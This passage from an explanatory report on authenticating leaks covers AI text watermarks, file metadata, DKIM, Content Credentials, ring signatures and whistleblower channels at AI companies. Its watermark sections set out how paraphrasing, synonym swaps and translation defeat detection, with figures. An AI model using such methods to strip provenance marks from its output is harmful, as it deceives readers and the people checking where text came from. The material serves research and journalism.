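The green-list bonus slightly distorts the model's choices. SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri, Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this. The program draws several candidate words using the model's ordinary probabilities. It then uses the key and the preceding words to compute a random-looking number, called a g-value, for each candidate. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament, and the one with the higher g-value wins each match. Adding rounds makes the watermark stronger.

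The simplest tournament has two candidates. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50 percent, the program draws "grey" twice a quarter of the time, "overcast" twice a quarter of the time, and one of each half the time. The key matters only when the two candidates differ. If it favours "grey" at this point in the text, the model writes "grey" 75 percent of the time. At other points it will favour "overcast" just as often, so over many contexts each word appears as often as it would without the watermark.

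The same arithmetic explains why some texts can carry only a weak watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton that has reached the word "Principia". If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99 percent, two draws will differ only about 2 percent of the time, so the key can rarely affect which word is chosen. Computer code, formulas and short factual answers have the same problem.

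The detector recalculates the g-values of a text's words and tests whether their average is higher than chance would produce. Google's released detector can also return "uncertain".

Google tested the watermark on live Gemini traffic by comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked answers. It found no significant difference across about 20 million responses. According to Nature Asia, the publisher's summary of the research, this result applies to the "non-distortionary" mode, while another mode makes the mark stronger but slightly lowers quality. The ratings are reassuring about quality, but Google ran the test itself and published only totals, as Nemecek and colleagues point out. The test also did not measure how often the detector finds the mark.

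Google DeepMind (2024) said that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet", and Google later acknowledged that paraphrasing and translation weaken the signal. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. When set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts, the detector found the mark in 39 percent of marked passages of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and in 56 to 59 percent of those twice as long. It did little better than guessing on code. The researchers used the plain average of g-values rather than the trained detector that Google also distributes, so Google may do better with Gemini. Still, a short leaked memo could easily carry a mark that goes undetected.

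### The legal duties and who marks text now

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. It has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. Information Age reports an exception for "very short text". The Act does not require watermarks, but a voluntary code that about 190 organisations have signed accepts them as one technique and commits signatories to providing a way to detect their marks.

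The Act also requires some publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes an exception for text that a person has reviewed, so a newspaper's edited story about an AI-drafted memo should normally need no label.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in the same month, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for checking them. These requirements do not apply to text.

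OpenAI had a text watermark in 2024. The Decoder reported that it was said to be 99.9 percent effective on long enough passages, but that OpenAI held it back, partly because users might move to rivals without one. OpenAI announced a new watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. The table combines details from Nemecek and colleagues, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* and Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

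| Company | Text it marks | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Output of current and many older Claude models, worldwide, with no way to opt out | Approved bodies, including regulators, police, media, fact-checkers and researchers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, in a rollout that began in October 2026; elsewhere only if a business customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

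The French company Mistral described its own watermarking method on 2 December in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. It reported detecting 91 to 95 percent of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging one unmarked text in 1,000.

Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people cannot test for Claude's mark. OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because it could miss marks or produce false positives. Open access would also let anyone revise a text until the detector stopped finding the mark. But with access restricted, a small newsroom has to apply to each company separately, because every provider uses its own key and no shared detector exists. A negative result from Anthropic does not show whether the text came from Gemini or ChatGPT.

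### Editing and false attribution

OpenAI's own tests suggest that fairly modest editing defeats textGrain. Under good conditions, with a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones. Detection rates were much lower for mathematics. According to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news report, replacing a tenth of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17 percent.

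Part of the reason is that OpenAI deliberately limits how much of the model's randomness textGrain may use up, because a strong watermark with a fixed key makes a chatbot's answers to the same question more alike. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) shows that this limit makes the signal fainter. Even so, *TextSeal2* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that textGrain detected more of the marked text than several other earlier methods that left answers equally varied.

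*EntroBench* (2026) found that ordinary things users do with AI text can substantially weaken its watermark, even if they aren't trying to remove it. Anthropic expects Claude's mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. However, a source who uses a tool advertised as a watermark remover cannot be sure it works. Nemecek and colleagues describe one that collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it had any effect.

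A watermark can also appear in text whose content came entirely from a person. When Claude translates a letter, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the mark. If Majad Khan's brother had written his reference in another language and used a watermarked chatbot to translate it, a detector could not have distinguished the translation from a reference the chatbot made up.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) and the law firm Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* both warn that text Claude has only proofread may carry the mark. Anthropic says a few corrections may be too few to register. The green-list formula shows how both can be right. If Claude changes 60 words of a 2,000-word complaint and 65 percent of the words it writes are green, that adds only about nine green words to the expected 1,000, and z is about 0.4. If Claude rewrites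 the whole complaint at the same rate, z is about 13. The result therefore depends on how much the chatbot changed, which may be more than the writer asked for.

Someone trying to discredit a genuine memo could have a chatbot rewrite it and circulate the watermarked version as the original leak. The chatbot would have to change the wording, because the watermark is embedded through word choice and an exact copy leaves no words to choose. A source who had kept the original could expose the switch by comparing the two.

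A more skilled forger might work out which words a key favours and plant a mark without using the model. Cryptographers have designed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key but only the key's owner can produce, which would make such forgery much harder. The companies' current watermarks use secret keys. Nemecek and colleagues consider wrong attribution the least studied part of the subject. Error rates are particularly scarce for text that a person wrote and a model edited.

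### What a mark is worth when a document leaks

As with the badge in the food delivery hoax, a reliable detection shows that a particular company's model processed the text, but not what the person used the model for. Truthful sources who used a chatbot would be flagged along with hoaxers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of hoaxers and 40 percent of truthful sources use a watermarked chatbot, and that the detector finds 80 percent of the marks. It will then flag 48 percent of hoaxes and 32 percent of true leaks. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a hoax by only 1.5, and finding no mark multiplies them by about 0.76. Neither result should change an editor's mind much. A clean result will probably become even less informative, because hoaxers who know about watermarks can choose a model that has none.

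A watermark is much more informative if it contradicts a claim about the document's history. The fake Uber report was dated October 2024. Anthropic introduced its text watermark in August 2026, so a Claude watermark in a report said to be untouched since 2024 would disprove that claim. The reporter should still ask whether the source used Claude to translate or summarise a real report.

In an American court, a watermark would have one advantage over most expert opinions on style, because someone can calculate its false-positive rate. But that rate assumes the text contains no AI wording, which isn't true of a human draft edited with AI. No provider had published its detector's calibration when Nemecek and colleagues wrote. Mikros thinks the weaknesses of current detection methods, including watermarks, raise doubts about their admissibility under *Daubert*.

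A person who disputes a match also has to rely on the provider's tool. That would be especially unfair if an AI company accused one of its employees of leaking, because the company would hold the key, run the detector and decide whether outside experts could test it.

### Marks that identify a user

Google's published scheme indicates only whether its mark is present. Other watermarks can carry a short hidden message, such as an account number, by letting each part of the message determine which words the model favours. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats identifying the user who produced a text as one of several uses of a watermark. A company could also do this without a hidden message, by giving each customer a separate key and checking which one matched a leaked document.

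The green-list formula gives an idea of how much text this would take. If a company tested a memo against a million users' keys and accepted any z above 4, it would expect about 30 false matches. Raising the threshold to about 5.6 would reduce the chance of any false match to roughly 1 percent. If 65 percent of the words are green, an unedited text reaches that score at about 350 words on average. A one-page memo could be enough to identify one user among a million, although editing would weaken this kind of mark as it does any other.

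A watermark unique to each account would be worse for a source than an employer's style comparison. AI rewriting hides a person's habits of wording, but the watermark in the rewritten text would point to the account that produced it. A watermark unique to each organisation would be less precise, but could still show that a leak came through the company's own chatbot subscription and not an employee's private account.

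None of the major providers is known to use marks of this kind. Anthropic says neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that could reveal a user, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI says its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI mark, which is a narrower assurance because it covers only what the detector reports to outsiders. Having several keys would not prove that a company was doing anything sinister, since Mistral's method uses many to keep answers varied.

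Nemecek and colleagues argue that no external test can distinguish one shared key from a separate key for each customer, so neither a worried user nor an honest company can prove its case. They propose independent audits of how companies assign and store keys, but no accredited body exists to do them. Anthropic already lets some businesses use its detector to check their own Claude output. If every customer shares a key, an employer with that access would learn only that Claude had processed a leaked memo, not whose account was used.

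A chatbot provider that keeps its users' chats could search them for the leaked wording, so a leaker might be identified even if the text has no watermark or one that carries no identity. If the leaker works for an AI company, that provider may be their employer.

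## Signed emails, Content Credentials and anonymous proofs of membership

Some evidence about a document does not depend on its wording. A file usually carries metadata, such as the date somebody created it, the software they used and how long they spent editing. Such metadata helped decide *COPA v Wright* (2024), a case in the High Court in London about who created Bitcoin.

### The forged Bitcoin documents

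In October 2008, somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the paper that first described Bitcoin. Craig Wright later claimed to be Satoshi and produced what looked like early drafts and notes. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) asked the High Court to declare that he was not Satoshi. In *COPA v Wright Judgment*, Mellor (2024) made that declaration and found that Wright had forged documents "on a grand scale". In an appendix, *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (High Court, 2024), the judge examined about 40 forgery allegations and upheld every one.

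One paper, dated December 2008, contained hidden timestamps from Grammarly, a writing assistant that did not exist in 2008, showing that somebody had worked on the paper in April 2017 or later. Another document, dated November 2008, described Bitcoin as a future system. Hidden remnants of an earlier version described it in the present tense and matched an article that Wright had published in 2019. The metadata also recorded more than 57 days of editing, although the file was last saved less than two days after it was created. Wright blamed remote-access software and the way he had copied the file, but the expert evidence was that only backdating could explain it.

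Dating a file often takes outside knowledge as well. Wright said in 2019 that bank records would prove he paid for Bitcoin's web domain. His screenshots of those records were from 2018, when the bank's 2008 records were no longer accessible. He later admitted that the screenshots were not authentic and said they had come from an anonymous Reddit user.

Wright also relied on a photo of a coffee-stained printout of the Bitcoin paper, taken with a Samsung phone that went on sale in 2019. The printout matched a PDF whose metadata showed several signs of backdating. This was stronger evidence against the printout than the phone's release date, because anyone can photograph an old printout with a new phone.

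Wright argued that employees might have opened or edited his files. This is a reasonable objection to any single oddity, since a computer's clock can be wrong and copying a file can change its dates. Mellor accepted that this mattered but found that it could not explain all the signs of forgery. He also noted that the experts had not relied on metadata alone.

After COPA's forensic expert had filed his first report, Wright produced more documents, nearly all in formats that store little or no metadata. COPA asked the court to infer that he had chosen those formats to leave less evidence to examine. But experts could still test his claim that he had written the Bitcoin paper in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for some of the new files. A specialist concluded that the claim was false, and Wright's own expert agreed.

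### What the files could not show

The file evidence showed that the documents were not what Wright said they were. It could not show by itself that he wasn't Satoshi, since people sometimes forge evidence for true claims. Mellor called the forgeries "just one factor". He reasoned that the real Satoshi would not have needed to forge anything, and pointed to technical errors that Satoshi would not have made.

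Mellor also relied partly on style. He found Satoshi's posts and emails calm, precise and collaborative, and wrote that Wright "just doesn't sound or act like Satoshi". That is weak evidence of identity, because people under hostile cross-examination rarely sound as they do in friendly emails, but the other evidence was strong enough without it. The trial did not reveal who Satoshi was, and Mellor thought that several people had probably contributed to Bitcoin. The High Court's *COPA v Wright Approved Judgment on Liability for Contempt* (2024) records that the Court of Appeal refused Wright permission to appeal in November 2024.

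Satoshi could have offered better proof with a digital signature. A signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to calculate a signature for a particular message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Satoshi could have signed a new message with a key from one of the earliest Bitcoin transactions. The message has to be new because a cheat could copy an old signature. Wright never gave a proper signature in public, and argued that signing shows only that somebody has the key. He was right about that, since people can steal or share keys, but his argument does not explain why he failed to produce a signature.

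### How a mail server signs an email

Most people have never signed anything this way, but their email provider often does it for them. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) is an anti-spam standard in which the sender's mail server signs each outgoing message. *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (Levine, 2016) outlines the process. Suppose an engineer sends a message from an address at example.com.

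1. The company's mail server runs the body of the email through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string.
2. The server puts this hash in a new header, then hashes that header together with others, such as the sender, date and subject.
3. It signs the second hash with the private key for example.com and attaches the signature.
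4. The recipient's server finds the public key for example.com in the internet's public directory of domain names, recalculates both hashes and checks the signature.

In short:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(chosen headers + hash(body)))

The signature stays with the message, so a reporter can repeat the check months later. In October 2016 WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. One suggested that Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat, had given the campaign early access to debate questions. Brazile suggested that somebody had doctored it. Robert Graham of the security blog Errata Security (2016) checked the signature and found it valid, so nobody had altered the signed text since it left the mail server.

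The cryptographer Matthew Green lists later examples in *Ok Google* (Cryptography Engineering, 2020). ProPublica used DKIM in 2017 to check emails that Donald Trump's lawyer Marc Kasowitz had allegedly sent to a critic, and the Associated Press used it in 2018 on leaked emails about a Russian lawyer.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed email can still be wrong. Another verified message in the Podesta collection contained a claim that Tim Kaine had learned long in advance that he would be Clinton's running mate. PolitiFact's *Are Clinton WikiLeaks emails doctored* pointed out that the signature did not show whether the claim was true. A signature also cannot show whether a leaker has held back a reply that changes the meaning of the exchange.

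The signature identifies a domain, not a person. Callas (2016), one of DKIM's authors, warned in the same online discussion as Levine that a legitimate user of a mail system can forge a message from another user and still get a valid signature. The signing domain may also differ from the one in the sender's address, because many organisations pay someone else to run their email.

Anyone who steals a domain's private key can sign whatever they like and backdate it. Levine thought this unlikely in the Podesta case, since the thieves had tricked Podesta into giving up his account and there was no evidence that they had broken into Gmail. Callas replied that such keys had been stored on mail servers for a long time. A signature is therefore less convincing when the leaker may have controlled the whole mail server.

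Sometimes a reporter cannot run the check. The Daily Caller News Foundation explains that archived messages can no longer be verified if the domain replaces its public key without keeping the old one available. Some of the Podesta emails had no signature. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* warns that forwarding a message in the usual way removes the headers the check needs, so the source has to send the original as an attachment. Email between colleagues may never be signed because it may never leave the company's own system, which is a serious problem for anyone leaking internal discussions. A failed check does not prove tampering, as Durusau noted when listing which of the Podesta emails had passed.

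Green wants to weaken this evidence. DKIM was designed to stop spam, but it also lets thieves and blackmailers prove that stolen emails are real. He proposes that providers change their keys often and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge an old email, so a valid signature would no longer prove that one was real. Willison, in a post also titled *Ok Google*, calls this a neat solution. Publishing the keys would protect victims of hacking, but a whistleblower who waited a year to come forward would lose the same proof. A reporter could still rely on an old email if someone trustworthy had recorded a successful signature check before the provider published the key.

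### Content Credentials

A DKIM signature covers a message at the moment of sending. Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), give a file a signed history. The basic unit is a manifest, which contains statements about the file, such as which camera took a photo or what somebody did to it afterwards, and hashes that tie those statements to the content (C2PA, 2026). A signature covers both the statements and the hashes.

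A camera or program usually makes this signature, using a certificate issued to the company behind it, so a valid credential tends to show which product processed a file, not who was using it. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities whose certificates a checker should trust.

Suppose an engineer photographs a test log with a phone that supports the standard. The phone attaches and signs a manifest, which may include the phone's model and GPS location. When she crops the picture in a program that also supports the standard, the program keeps the phone's manifest and adds its own, recording the crop, so a reader can trace the picture back to the original photo. She can also have such a program remove a statement such as the location, but the new manifest will show that something is missing. If she edits the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the hashes no longer match and the check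 fails.

A successful check would be good evidence that nobody had retouched the photo. It would not show that the log was genuine, since she could have photographed a fake one.

Anyone can strip a manifest from a file, for instance by taking a screenshot. The result looks like a file that never had credentials, so a missing manifest is very little help in judging whether a document is authentic. C2PA addresses this by keeping a copy of the manifest in a searchable database, where software can find it using an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint calculated from its content. This helps photographers whose work has lost its credit line, but it endangers leakers, because a screenshot that seems clean could lead back to a record of the original.

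### Credentials in plain text

A PDF can hold a manifest, but a plain text file contains only characters, so C2PA's guidance for software developers suggests storing the manifest separately. C2PA (2026) then announced in February that version 2.3 of the standard also covers plain text documents.

C2PA's method hides the manifest among the characters of the text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", which normally adjust the look of the character before them. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that C2PA uses one selector for each possible value of a byte, so a string of them can encode any data. The text looks the same, and the hidden data is meant to survive copying and pasting.

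Constable and Hadley object that this breaks Unicode's rules, which require a selector to follow the character it modifies. In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software should display misplaced selectors as missing characters, partly because invisible text can deceive users. A hidden manifest would then appear as a long row of boxes or similar symbols. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* clarified the wording of the rules.

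C2PA has since added other ways to mark text. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods in version 2.4: the invisible characters, a labelled block for structured text files, and a script or link for web pages. None of them survives retyping, though a watermark in the choice of words would. Rewriting the text with a chatbot also breaks the link to the original manifest.

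### How the same records identify a source

The details that exposed Wright's forgeries would be just as useful to an employer looking for a leaker. Wright's files contained authors' names, editing times and remnants of deleted text. An employer could compare the editing times in a leaked report with its login records. A source might delete a sentence because it would identify them, without realising that the file still contains it.

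Photos create similar risks. Only a few people on a team might own a particular model of phone, and a GPS location could show that somebody took the picture at home.

Identifying details are harder to remove from an email. The source can usually delete headers that other mail servers added after the message was signed, but the signature normally covers the "To" line, so removing the recipient's address makes the check fail. If a manager sent the same announcement to each employee separately, the copy that a reporter can verify may also show who leaked it.

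Invisible characters could also reveal who leaked a memo, with or without Content Credentials. A company could hide a different sequence of them in each employee's copy. Pasting the memo into a message might copy the sequence too, but retyping it would not.

A source therefore has good reason to remove metadata, and a reporter should not treat its absence as a sign of forgery. Wright's later files looked suspicious because he produced them just after an expert discredited the earlier ones, and because he had refused to let COPA inspect the devices they came from. An ordinary source could show a reporter the original file and ask them to publish only a retyped version. The reporter would then know who the source was, and a court might order the reporter to name them.

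### Ring signatures

An employee can also prove that they belong to a group without revealing their identity, even to the reporter. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman described a way to do this, called a ring signature, in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). They imagined a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist something about the prime minister. An ordinary signature would identify the minister, and an unsigned letter could come from anyone. A ring signature shows that one of the ministers signed the letter, but not which one.

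Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each have a public key, and Ben wants to leak a memo. Each public key defines a function that anyone can compute but only the key's owner can reverse. In simplified form, Ben signs the memo as follows.

1. He derives a target number from the memo, say 100.
2. He picks random numbers for Ann and Cara and puts them through their functions, which gives 31 and 47.
3. He subtracts these from the target, so his own function has to give 22.
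4. He uses his private key to find a number for which it does.

Ben then publishes the memo and the three starting numbers, a, b and c. Anyone can check that:

f_Ann(a) + f_Ben(b) + f_Cara(c) = 100

Only someone who can reverse one of the three functions can complete the last step, so the signer must be Ann, Ben or Cara. The published numbers look equally random whichever of them signed. The real scheme replaces the addition with a chain of encryption steps, because a plain sum would be easier to forge.

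Even someone with unlimited computing power, or with all three private keys, could not tell from the signature that Ben made it. Ann and Cara do not have to agree to take part, or even know about it, and the group has no administrator who could later reveal Ben's name.

Few employees have public keys, and Ben would draw attention by asking colleagues to create them. The reporter also needs to know that the keys belong to those colleagues, since a hoaxer could create three keys and sign as a member of an imaginary team. A company, union or professional body would have to publish a reliable list of keys and their owners.

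### Proving an email domain without revealing the address

Newer systems don't need such a list because they use signatures that companies already produce. They rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else about it. For example, an employee can prove that they hold a token signed by Google for some address at a particular company, while keeping the address secret.

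*StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) describes an app that lets employees show that a message came from someone with an account at their company, without revealing who. An employee writes a message and signs in with their work Google account. Google returns a signed token containing their name, their email address, the company's domain and a hash of the message. Their browser then generates a proof that Google signed a token containing this domain and hash. The app publishes the message, the domain and the proof. The employee's name and address never leave their device, and any reader can check the proof.

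The proof protects the employee from readers and the app, but not necessarily from Google or the employer. Google handles the hash and the account name together, so if it kept a record of both, anyone who obtained that record could hash the published message and look up the account. An employer whose staff use Google accounts may also be able to see which outside apps they have signed in to.

ZK Email applies the same idea to DKIM signatures. An employee could use it to prove that a company's server signed an email containing a certain sentence, without revealing the address in the "To" line. But the employer could still look up who received that email.

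Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes three prototypes from a 2025 collaboration between Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab and Psst, a nonprofit for whistleblowers. Each is meant to prove a whistleblower's employment without alerting the employer.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed email | The employee sends a randomly generated grocery list from their work address to their personal one, and the tool checks its DKIM signature | The employer can see the grocery list |
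| Existing account | A browser extension proves that a site such as LinkedIn has confirmed the employee's work address, without showing the full address | The employee must already have confirmed the address there |
| Office network | The employee contacts the tool from the office, through a connection that looks like a visit to an ordinary website | Visitors may use the same network, and small companies often have no recognisable one |

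The list has to be random because anyone who has received an email from the company already has a message with a valid signature, but only someone who can send from the company's domain can produce a signed message containing words the tool has just chosen. An employer that knew about the tool could search its outgoing mail for grocery lists, but Trapp says other kinds of message would also work. The LinkedIn method also works for people who confirmed their address before leaving the company.

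The hoaxer who sent Casey Newton a fake Uber badge would have had trouble producing a proof like this, since sending email from Uber's domain is much harder than making a picture of a badge. But it would not have stopped a real Uber employee in another department from inventing the same document, and someone who had broken into an employee's account could also have produced the proof.

### Three thousand employees or forty readers

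A membership proof hides its author among everyone who could have made it. At a company with 3,000 employees, the proof alone leaves each of them with a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the source. But if the message describes a file that only 40 of them had opened, the employer can ignore the other 2,960 without breaking any cryptography, and the chance for each of the 40 rises to 1 in 40.

The smaller group also makes every other clue more likely to expose the source. Suppose the employer compares the message with its employees' emails and the comparison points to Ben. In the earlier illustration with blog posts, a match had a likelihood ratio of about 216 on original text and about 9 after AI rewriting. If everyone in the group is otherwise equally likely to be the source, those ratios give the following chances that it is Ben.

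| Evidence from style | Ben's chance among 3,000 | Ben's chance among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| Match after AI rewriting (ratio 9) | 0.3% | 19% |
| Match on original text (ratio 216) | 7% | 85% |

Ben's ring signature is equally sound in every row. The percentages, like those for the bloggers, assume the real author is on the list.

Sending several messages can shrink the group further. If Ben leaks two files, one read by 40 people and the other by 60, and only six people have read both, an employer that believes one person leaked them will have six suspects. An ordinary ring signature does not show that the same person signed both messages, but Ben's writing style might, or he might mention the earlier leak.

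Ben can choose whose keys to include in a ring signature, and a smaller ring is sometimes better. If he signs as one of 3,000 employees, the reporter learns only that he works for the company, but if he signs as one of the 40 with access to the file, the reporter has much stronger evidence that he knows what he is talking about. An employer that already has an access log it trusts learns almost nothing new from the smaller ring. But if the employer doesn't know how far the file has spread, the smaller ring harms Ben by ruling out anyone outside the 40 who might have seen a copy.

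## Reporting channels for people who work at AI companies

In 2025 two people who said they helped build large AI models anonymously accused their employers of misconduct. Neither publicly proved where they worked. Outsiders could check some of the allegations, but not those that depended on inside knowledge.

### The Llama 4 and Pangu allegations

The day after Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, somebody posted about them on 1Point3Acres, a forum popular with Chinese people in North America. The writer claimed to be a former Meta employee, according to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*. In the translation given in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the writer said that the models kept falling short of the best open ones, and that the leadership had therefore suggested adding the test sets of various benchmarks to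 the later stages of training. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without being good at the task. The writer said they had resigned over this and had asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained its Llama 4 models on test sets. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that he blamed the models' uneven performance on bugs after a fast rollout.

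LMArena, a site that ranks models by having people choose between their answers, ranked a version of Llama 4 that Meta had not released. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This supports the general suspicion that Meta made Llama 4 look better than it was, but it does not show that anyone trained the models on test questions, and no public evidence has confirmed that.

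The Pangu dispute began on 4 July 2025, when an unnamed outsider calling themselves HonestAGI posted a paper about Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model on GitHub, a code-sharing site. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The author found a correlation of 0.927 between certain internal parameters of Pangu and those of Qwen-2.5 14B, a model from Huawei's rival Alibaba. The author also found a line in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

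Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the next day that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. That could explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse a rival's program for running a model without copying the trained model itself. The correlation is harder to explain, but its value as evidence depends on how closely models with no shared origin resemble each other on the same measure. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

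An anonymous letter on GitHub then made a similar accusation. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* describes its writer as a Huawei employee who alleged that the company had used other firms' models to catch up with rivals. Nobody has publicly established who wrote the letter or confirmed that Huawei copied Qwen.

HonestAGI's anonymity mattered less than the letter writer's because anyone with the two models could repeat the parameter comparison, whereas the letter's credibility depended on its writer's access to the team. The Llama post had the same weakness as the letter, and its writer reported some of it as hearsay, including the claim that a senior Meta executive had resigned for the same reason.

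If the story was true, the Llama writer also gave Meta an easy way to identify them, because very few people can have resigned that week and asked for their name to be taken off the report. Readers could not use this detail to check the writer's identity.

### A critic with a name and a dataset

A worker at the US Department of Veterans Affairs openly criticised an AI tool and backed his criticism with data. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reports that the worker joined in October 2020 as a Presidential Innovation Fellow to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The department said its tool cut three to five days from each decision and saved $1.5 million in labour costs.

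He tested the tool and told his supervisor in March 2021 that the data did not support those assertions. His larger analysis of 716,000 claims found that the tool slowed processing by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims. In April, with the department's approval, he published a blog post about the problems. The department then put a new version into production without changing the underlying classifier, and he took his concerns to the chief technology officer.

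In July the department withdrew the tool because its model probably did not shorten waiting times. The day before, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the worker's contract. The department removed the worker on 7 July, although it had rated his performance "Fully Successful".

A board that hears federal employees' appeals dismissed his case without deciding whether the department had retaliated. On 22 September 2026, more than five years after he lost his job, a federal appeals court reversed the dismissal because his disclosures were detailed and well supported enough for the case to proceed. The court has not found that the department retaliated.

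The department withdrew the tool, which is good evidence that he was right about it. Nobody needed to examine his prose, and the same dataset would have been nearly as persuasive from an anonymous sender. Staying anonymous would have been difficult, though, because few people are likely to have had both the data and a reason to analyse it. He also had a legal claim because he worked for the government. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. An engineer at a private AI company who did the same thing would have to base a claim on another law.

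### The channels that exist now

People who work at AI companies can report to a European regulator, to American authorities or to their own employer, and can get advice from independent organisations first. The laws and official guidance on these channels do not mention AI-drafted reports, so they contain no rule against using a chatbot to write a report and no guidance for investigators on how to assess one written that way.

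At the end of November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a tool for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can stay anonymous even to the AI Office. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where they can follow a report's progress and answer further questions without giving a name. Of the official channels covered here, this one provides most clearly for anonymous follow-up.

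People could easily choose the wrong form, because the AI Office has a separate tool for general complaints. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires anyone using it to give their identity and contact details.

Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported when the tool launched that legal protection against retaliation would apply only from August 2026. That date has passed, but European employment protection may not help an employee in California against an American employer. The employee might still prefer the EU tool if they doubt that an American office would understand the report, as Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests.

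California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful models to let certain employees report dangers to the company anonymously. According to the text published by FindLaw, the company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least quarterly, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

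A company needs some way to reach the person who made a report to send them monthly updates, but the law does not say that investigators must be able to question that person without learning who they are. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that companies can probably work out who wrote an internal report, particularly if they open the channel only to the few employees the law requires them to cover. The law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify the writer.

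Those "covered employees" are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The term might include most safety staff or only a few specialists. They may report a danger that breaks no law, but only if a single incident could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Good faith is enough to use the internal channel, but the law also requires reasonable cause for their belief before it protects them. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them.

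A covered employee may take the same concerns to California's attorney general or a federal authority. Any employee may report a breach of the law, including a false statement about catastrophic risk that SB 53 prohibits. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the state's external channels don't have to meet any standard of anonymity or confidentiality. A caller can withhold their name, but would then need another way to receive questions. SB 53 does not explicitly protect someone who goes to the press.

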